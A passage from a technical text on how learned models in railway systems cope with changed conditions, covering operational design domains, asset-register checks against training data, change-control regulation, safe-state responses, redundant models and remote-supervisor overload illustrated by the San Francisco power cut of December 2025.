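Averages can hide a problem that affects a small group. In the mammography data, only 6 per cent of the women imaged on the two scanner models were imaged on the newer one. The recall rate was far higher on the newer model, but the combined rate was 6.6 per cent, only 0.3 points above the older model's. Separate figures for each model reveal the difference, but small groups take a long time to provide enough cases. Kelly and colleagues estimate that a reliable comparison needs 150 to 200 cancers in each group, and their whole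 London trial found 73. A railway with a few machines of a new type, each rarely faulty, would presumably have to wait even longer.

The last condition is a supervisor who assumes that the model is still operating in the conditions it was trained for. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) analyses this using a method from safety engineering, which treats the supervisor as a controller who acts on a mental picture of the system. In one of the paper's scenarios, conditions change, the model generalises poorly and the monitoring misses the shift. The supervisor then keeps following safety procedures that no longer suit the system. The paper offers no measurements, so this condition is inferred for learned models.

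Fort Totten shows this with conventional equipment. The Metro's systems engineer knew that crews were changing the transmitter power when they fitted the new components. He wasn't concerned, because he had heard that they tested each circuit at three points, but the standard procedure still required a test at only one. The driver of the second train probably trusted the system too. According to a passenger, she announced that there was a train ahead. When the permitted speed returned, she had good reason to think that the other train had moved on. The NTSB cites research showing that people often fail to notice when highly reliable automation goes wrong.

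Barrett and colleagues add that organisations become complacent when nothing seems to go wrong. The Rosslyn circuit's clean record was misleading. After Fort Totten, the NTSB had the Metro search its archives, which went back to October 1988. The circuit had been intermittently failing to detect trains since that month, nearly 17 years before two drivers had to brake.

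## Operating limits, change control and the safe state

Railways plan most of the changes that cause distribution shift. They order new point machines, design new junctions and book crews, often years before a learned model receives any unfamiliar input. Engineers can therefore compare a planned change with the model's training data and decide in advance what the model may do once the change is made. For unplanned shifts, the railway needs a safe response to an alarm, and that response must work even when many trains need it at once.

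### Writing down the operating conditions

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions engineers designed a system for. *Specification of Operational Design Domain in Rail* (DIN DKE SPEC 99004, 2025), from the German standards body DIN, gives a vocabulary for describing these conditions for fully automated trains. It sorts them into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements (things that move).

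DIN divides the life of an ODD into eleven phases, ending with operation and monitoring. Engineers decide how to monitor the limits much earlier, in the design phase where they also balance the training data.

The specification doesn't describe the ODD of any particular route or set requirements for safety functions such as detecting people in a hazardous area. A railway that follows it describes its operating conditions in standard terms, but still has to show that its model is safe in them.

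A good limit is one that a program can check. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues give the example of a model that detects defects in photographs of welds. Experts limited the brightness of the image and allowed the part to be rotated by up to 30 degrees either way and displaced by up to 5 millimetres. A program can measure all three, but it couldn't check a limit such as "normal lighting".

### The domain and the training support

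Engineers choose the ODD, but the training support depends on where the data came from, so the two can differ. For example, a hypothetical fault detector's ODD might cover all electric point machines on main lines between −15 and 35 degrees, while its training data come from type A and type B machines between −15 and 40 degrees. The railway set the upper limit at 35 because the detector raised too many false alarms in hotter weather.

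| Recording | Inside the ODD | Inside the training support | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A at 10 degrees | Yes | Yes | Use the model |
| Type C at 10 degrees | Yes | No | Test the model on type C first |
| Type A at 38 degrees | No | Yes | Inspect by hand, because the model is known to do badly |
| Type C at 38 degrees | No | No | Inspect by hand |

The type C machine at 10 degrees is the most dangerous case, because the railway has approved the model for it without any evidence. A monitor that checked only the temperature and the kind of line would accept the recording.

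Engineers could close this gap by listing types A and B in the ODD instead of "all electric point machines", but they would then have to revise the ODD for every new type. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues consider drift detection feasible but see more difficulty in what follows detection, because retraining a model can mean changing its ODD, which is slow and costly. Engineers therefore have a reason to write the ODD broadly, and a broad ODD can include equipment not yet designed.

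*Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation* (2025), a paper from the University of York, argues for much narrower limits. Apart from weather, lighting and the occasional obstacle, a line looks the same on every journey, so the paper proposes analysing safety route by route, much as drivers must learn a route before working on it. It also favours starting from the hazards any system would meet on the route, rather than from those a particular system can handle.

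The paper's experiment used 25 runs of one simulated route into Newcastle to compare two methods of predicting the driver's next control input. One method weighted all measurements equally, and the other used weights that a railway professional had chosen for each stage of the journey. While the train was cruising, the equal-weight method was right 65 to 75 per cent of the time. The expert-weighted method was right about 80 per cent of the time, or 90 per cent if it also knew the previous inputs. These results support the use of route knowledge, but the experiment covered only one route and one layout, so it can't show how much a new signal or junction would reduce accuracy.

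British drivers should be able to see a signal for 4 to 8 seconds before passing it, which at 125 mph means seeing it from 220 to 440 metres away. The paper also reports an informal test in which a detector trained on the Hamburg dataset OSDaR23 produced no valid detection in British images taken 400 metres from green signals. An ODD for a signal reader therefore needs a maximum distance, and that distance limits the train's speed.

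### Comparing the asset register with the training data

Most railways keep an asset register, a list of their equipment with its type, location and installation date. The team developing a model can keep a matching training inventory, which counts the training and test examples from each type of equipment. Comparing the two shows where the railway has no evidence of how the model performs.

Let $g(a)$ be the register's description of asset $a$, and let $n_h(g)$ and $n_f(g)$ be the numbers of healthy and faulty test recordings from equipment with that description. The check permits full use of the model on $a$ only if

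$$n_h(g(a)) \ge m_h \quad \text{and} \quad n_f(g(a)) \ge m_f$$

and the model has performed well enough on those recordings. The two counts need separate minimums because faults are so rare. As in the earlier example, 300 healthy recordings without an error put the false-alarm rate below about 1 per cent. If the model also detects all of 60 faults, its miss rate is below about 5 per cent. With those minimums, part of a hypothetical result might look like this:

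| Points | Entry in the register | Healthy tests | Faulty tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | Type A, controller software 3 | 4,000 | 90 | Use the model |
| 102 | Type B, controller software 3 | 1,200 | 15 | Act on alarms, but keep routine inspections |
| 103 | Type A, controller software 4 from March | 0 | 0 | Test the new software before March |
| 104 | Type C from June | 0 | 0 | Record faults on a test bench before June |

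The check can include planned equipment, so points 103 and 104 are flagged months before they produce a recording. For a model that reads signals, each train could carry a list of the signals the model has not been tested on, and ignore the model's readings of them.

Software can already do part of this. Fraunhofer's *Railway AI Systems* describes the ODD Workbench, a tool that compares a machine-readable ODD with the labels in a model's training data and with existing test data, then draws the overlaps and gaps. The tool compares categories of conditions, while the check above would also look up each piece of equipment, so somebody would have to keep the register accurate.

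### What the register misses

DB InfraGO installed about 1,900 new sets of points in 2025. If staff recorded even 2 per cent of them wrongly, the check would give the wrong result for about 38. Settings are even harder to track, because a register may record the make of a component but not how a technician adjusted it. A good register would probably have included the new device at Fort Totten, but it might not have included the change in transmitter power that exposed the fault.

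A detector for unfamiliar inputs can help find errors in the register. If it repeatedly raises alarms about a machine registered as an ordinary type A, either the machine is faulty or the record is wrong, and both justify a visit. But a lack of alarms about a type C machine is no reason to trust the model on it.

Engineers can only partly predict wear from the register. If the oldest machine in the training data was 12 years old and stays in service, the check can flag it when it turns 13, because the model has no data from machines that old. But two machines of the same age can be in very different condition if one has been poorly lubricated or carries heavier traffic. Engineers need drift tests and inspections to detect wear that age doesn't predict.

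The operating limits must specify how strictly to check for unexpected combinations of attributes. Six attributes with five possible values each give $5^6$, or 15,625, combinations, and requiring test data for every one will block much of the network. Checking each attribute separately requires only 30 entries, but it will pass a motor and a type of points that were each tested but never together. Checking pairs is a reasonable compromise. There are 15 pairs of attributes with 25 combinations of values each, or 375 entries in total. This check still misses problems that arise only when three particular values occur together.

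The check cannot use an attribute that nobody thought to record. For example, a register may list a signal as "LED" but omit its pulse frequency, which can determine whether a camera sees the lamp. Whenever a model fails on equipment that passed the check, engineers should look for the missing attribute and add it.

### What the rules require when something changes

The main European rule for railway changes is the Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment, EU Regulation 402/2013. Whoever proposes a change must first decide whether it affects safety. If it does, the proposer judges whether it is significant by considering the worst credible consequence of failure, how new and complex the change is, and whether the railway can monitor and reverse it. The proposer must also consider earlier changes that were not judged significant.

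A significant change requires a full risk assessment. The proposer identifies the hazards and shows that each risk is acceptable, using established codes of practice, comparison with a similar system or an explicit estimate of the risk. An independent assessment body then checks the work.

Replacing one approved point machine with another may well be too routine to count as a significant change for the interlocking, but the proposer could easily overlook its effect on an advisory model that reads the machine's motor current, particularly if another department runs the model. The duty to consider earlier changes helps because a renewal programme can replace most of the equipment a model was trained on through many small jobs. A railway could also list on each change form the models that receive data from the equipment, so that the proposer can see which ones depend on it.

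Lefebvre Renard and colleagues state that many railway applications fall into the high-risk category of the EU's AI Act, which brings requirements for transparency, traceability and human oversight. However, under the Act as adopted in 2024, most of the high-risk requirements don't apply directly to products covered by EU rail interoperability law. Instead, the European Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes the rail rules.

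Where the 2024 text applies in full, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which is either a change to its intended purpose or a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects its compliance. Retraining a model could qualify, but installing new point machines around an unchanged model doesn't obviously do so, although it can raise the model's error rate more than retraining would.

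International guidance focuses more on operation. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI in safety-related systems, warns that some traditional software checks don't work for learned models, according to Lefebvre Renard and colleagues. For example, engineers often measure how much of a program's code their tests have run, but a neural network runs much the same code for every input. The report recommends protective system designs and monitoring in use. It sets no requirements, and Lefebvre Renard and colleagues describe it as an interim document while a more detailed specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is being prepared.

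Britain's rail regulator, ORR, has chosen to apply existing law to AI. Its *Safe AI Innovation Action Plan 2026* (2026) states that railway companies must manage digital risks, including those from AI, in the same way as traditional ones. In the plan, ORR also promised a Digital Safety Strategy and an accompanying chapter on the main risks, which its *Regulator sets action plan for safe adoption of AI* (2026) scheduled for the end of September. Updated guidance on how the Common Safety Method and Britain's main railway safety regulations apply to AI was due in the last quarter of 2026. A review of those regulations had found that few in the industry knew about the existing guidance and standards, so new documents alone may not change much.

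Britain's Train Protection and Warning System can brake a train that passes a red signal or approaches one too fast, but some places are exempt from it. According to ORR's *Command, controlling and signalling*, the regulator monitors whether these exemptions remain valid when signalling, trains or operating conditions change. The same principle would suit learned models, because their approval also depends on the conditions at the time. An approval could lapse when those conditions change, until someone has rechecked it.

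### Stopping and slowing down

When a monitor raises an alarm on a moving train, the obvious safe state is a standstill, but stopping carries its own risks. The train may stop in a tunnel or on a level crossing, and passengers sometimes climb out of stranded trains. Staff must then get traffic moving under degraded working, which ORR regards as vulnerable.

False stops therefore reduce safety as well as causing delay. A fleet of 200 trains that each run 18 hours a day accumulates 3,600 train-hours daily, so one false stop per 100 train-hours would mean 36 false stops a day. If each one delayed the stopped train by five minutes and four following trains by three minutes each, the daily total would be about ten hours of delay. Limiting the fleet to one false stop a day would require a rate of one per 3,600 train-hours. The camera detector in the earlier example, with 45 bursts of false alarms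 an hour, would have to reduce that rate by a factor of 162,000.

Running more slowly is often a better first response, because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. At the same braking rate, a train that needs 500 metres to stop from 100 km/h needs about 180 metres from 60 km/h and 80 metres from 40 km/h. In the example of the new signal head, the LED ring looked like an ordinary round lamp from far away. If the camera could recognise the ring from 200 metres, a train at 60 km/h would have 20 metres, or 1.2 seconds, to react before it had to brake. At 100 km/h, the camera would recognise the ring 300 metres too late for the train to stop at the signal.

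Slowing from 100 to 60 km/h for 5 kilometres adds about two minutes, which a railway can tolerate far more often than an emergency stop. Slowing down helps only if the model or its monitor performs better at short range, because a model that misreads a new aspect at every distance will still misread it at the lower speed.

### Checking the model's answer

A conventional program, such as the sign checker from the Thales case study, can reject the learned model's wrong answers before the train acts on them, but it will also reject some correct ones.

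On a hypothetical trip a train passes 200 signs. The model misreads 2 per cent of them, and the checker rejects 95 per cent of wrong readings and 3 per cent of correct ones.

| | Number per trip | Rejected | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong readings | 4 | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| Correct readings | 196 | 5.9 | 190.1 |

The checker removes nearly all the wrong readings, but it would reject almost ten readings per trip, most of them unnecessarily. Stopping the train each time would be intolerable. The rejections could be acceptable if the train first slowed slightly and tried again with the next few images, provided the readings didn't all fail for the same reason.

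A new sign design would give them the same reason. If 20 of the 200 signs were new and the checker rejected 90 per cent of correct readings of them, it would add about 17 false rejections per trip. These are right-side failures, and the railway can avoid them by updating the checker's rules when the new design enters the asset register. Loosening the rules for all signs to stop the false alarms would be more dangerous.

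Lefebvre Renard and colleagues propose another kind of check, a certificate that the answer would survive small changes to the input. For a model $f$ and an input $x$, a certificate of size $c$ means

$$\|\delta\| < c \;\Rightarrow\; f(x+\delta) = f(x)$$

One way to obtain it is to limit how fast the model's raw scores can change. If no score can change by more than $K$ times the size of a change in the input, the gap between the two highest scores, $z_1 - z_2$, shrinks by at most $2K\|\delta\|$. The answer is therefore stable for any change smaller than

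$$c = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{2K}$$

With scores of 10 and 4 and $K = 2$, this gives 1.5. When the certificate is too small, the system could switch to a safer mode, run a slower and more thorough check, or ask a person.

Certificates protect against noise and tampering, but they show only that an answer is stable. In the signal-head example, the overexposed red lamp had a hue of 3.6, and the model would still classify it as yellow unless the hue changed by more than 1.6. A typical yellow lamp, with a hue of 4, has a margin of 2. Any margin threshold high enough to reject the wrong answer would also reject many correct ones.

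### Several diverse models

Engineers can also run several models and compare their answers. If three models answer a yes-or-no question and each is wrong 2 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability

$$3p^2 - 2p^3 = 3(0.02)^2 - 2(0.02)^3 \approx 0.12\%$$

If the train proceeds only when all three permit it, the calculated risk is even lower, because all three are wrong together in only 0.0008 per cent of cases. However, they disagree in 5.9 per cent of cases, and each disagreement needs a response.

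This result depends mostly on the assumption that failures are independent. Safety engineers often allow for shared failures with a beta factor, $\beta$, the share of each component's failures that affect all the components at once. The table applies $\beta$ to the three models.

| Share of errors in common | Majority wrong | All three wrong | Models disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.12% | 0.0008% | 5.9% |
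| 10% | 0.30% | 0.20% | 5.3% |
| 50% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 2.9% |

If the three models have a tenth of their errors in common, the chance that all three are wrong at once is about 250 times what it would be if their errors were independent. The models also disagree less as they share more errors, so staff who judged the system by how often the models disagree would think it had improved.

New equipment is likely to increase the share of errors that the networks have in common. Three networks of different designs may make unrelated mistakes on familiar signals, but if none was trained on the new signal head, all three may mistake it for the most similar signal in their training data. Engineers probably gain more from different training data or different sensors than from a third network trained on the same images. A radio message giving the signal's aspect would be better still, because its errors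 depend little on how the lamp looks.

### Handing over to a person

A person can often resolve a case that no program was designed for, but needs time to understand it. A remote supervisor who takes 20 seconds to look at the images and decide is too slow for a train at 100 km/h. The train has to slow down or stop before the supervisor can safely help, so every handover causes some delay.

Railways also gain little from automation unless each supervisor looks after many trains. One person can do this when alarms are rare and unrelated, but a distribution shift can cause the same alarm on every train at once, which can leave supervisors with more alarms than they can handle. Driverless taxis have already had this problem.

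### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo, which runs the city's largest driverless taxi service, describes how its cars responded in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross, and sometimes request confirmation from remote staff before crossing. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them.

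According to Waymo's (2026) filing to California's transport regulator, some signals were dark from noon, but its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above normal, and cars waited at intersections for replies. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. More than 96 per cent of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the filing doesn't show how many happened at dark signals.

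The city's evidence is less reassuring. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended service, presumably because cars still had to get off the streets. One stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency workers had moved its cars, but the city had records of at least four and thought the true number was higher.

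Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent most of those calls on hold, including most of one 53-minute call. At a later city hearing, SFCTA, the county transportation authority, recorded Waymo's explanation that the surge in requests had delayed answers on the hotline too. The cars' backup and the hotline meant to back it up had therefore failed from the same cause.

The cars recognised the dark signals and asked for help as their designers had intended, so this was not a silent failure. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, called it an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars (Fortune, 2025). Waymo had designed for dark signals, so an ODD written for a single car would have included them. The company had not allowed for hundreds of cars meeting dark signals on the same evening.

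A simple model shows why the trouble could begin so suddenly. Let $N$ cars each drive for $D$ minutes on average between requests, then wait $W$ minutes for an answer. If staff can answer $R$ requests a minute and are fully occupied, the cars must send requests at that same rate, so $N/(D+W) = R$ and

$$W = \frac{N}{R} - D$$

A negative result means that staff can keep up. With 800 cars and 50 staff who need 30 seconds per request, $R$ is 100 requests per minute. There is no lasting queue if each car sends a request every ten minutes, but the average wait is three minutes if each sends one every five minutes. These inputs are hypothetical, but the number of staff is plausible. Waymo (2026) reported about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars.

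The real queue may have been worse, because waiting cars obstruct others. The Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School (Stanford CIS) notes that some of the taxis were blocking each other. Staff might have had to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car as a separate case.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. The company can also mark a whole area as having lost power, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. Both changes treat the shift as one event instead of hundreds of separate ones, but the second also removes some human checks when the streets are unusual. During the power cut, for example, police officers directed traffic at some intersections, where a car would be wrong to assume a four-way stop. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the company issued a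 recall in November 2026, in the form of a software update, partly because of how its cars handled manually controlled intersections.

A railway could create a similar surge by switching on a new type of signal overnight along a whole line. If 40 trains each met an unrecognised signal every ten minutes, and four supervisors needed three minutes per case, the formula would give an average wait of 20 minutes after every ten minutes of running. The queue would spread back along the line, because trains can't drive around each other and drivers normally have to treat an unlit or doubtful signal as if it showed its most restrictive aspect. ORR already watches for this kind of weakness in Britain's large signalling centres, where a single failure could affect a wide area.

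Unlike a power cut, the installation of the new signals is planned, so before switching them on the railway can use the timetable and the asset register to work out how many requests for help to expect. In this example, the supervisors can keep up only if each train sends a request no more than once every half hour. To bring the expected number within that limit, the railway could install the signals in stages, or test the model on them first and approve the ones it reads reliably.
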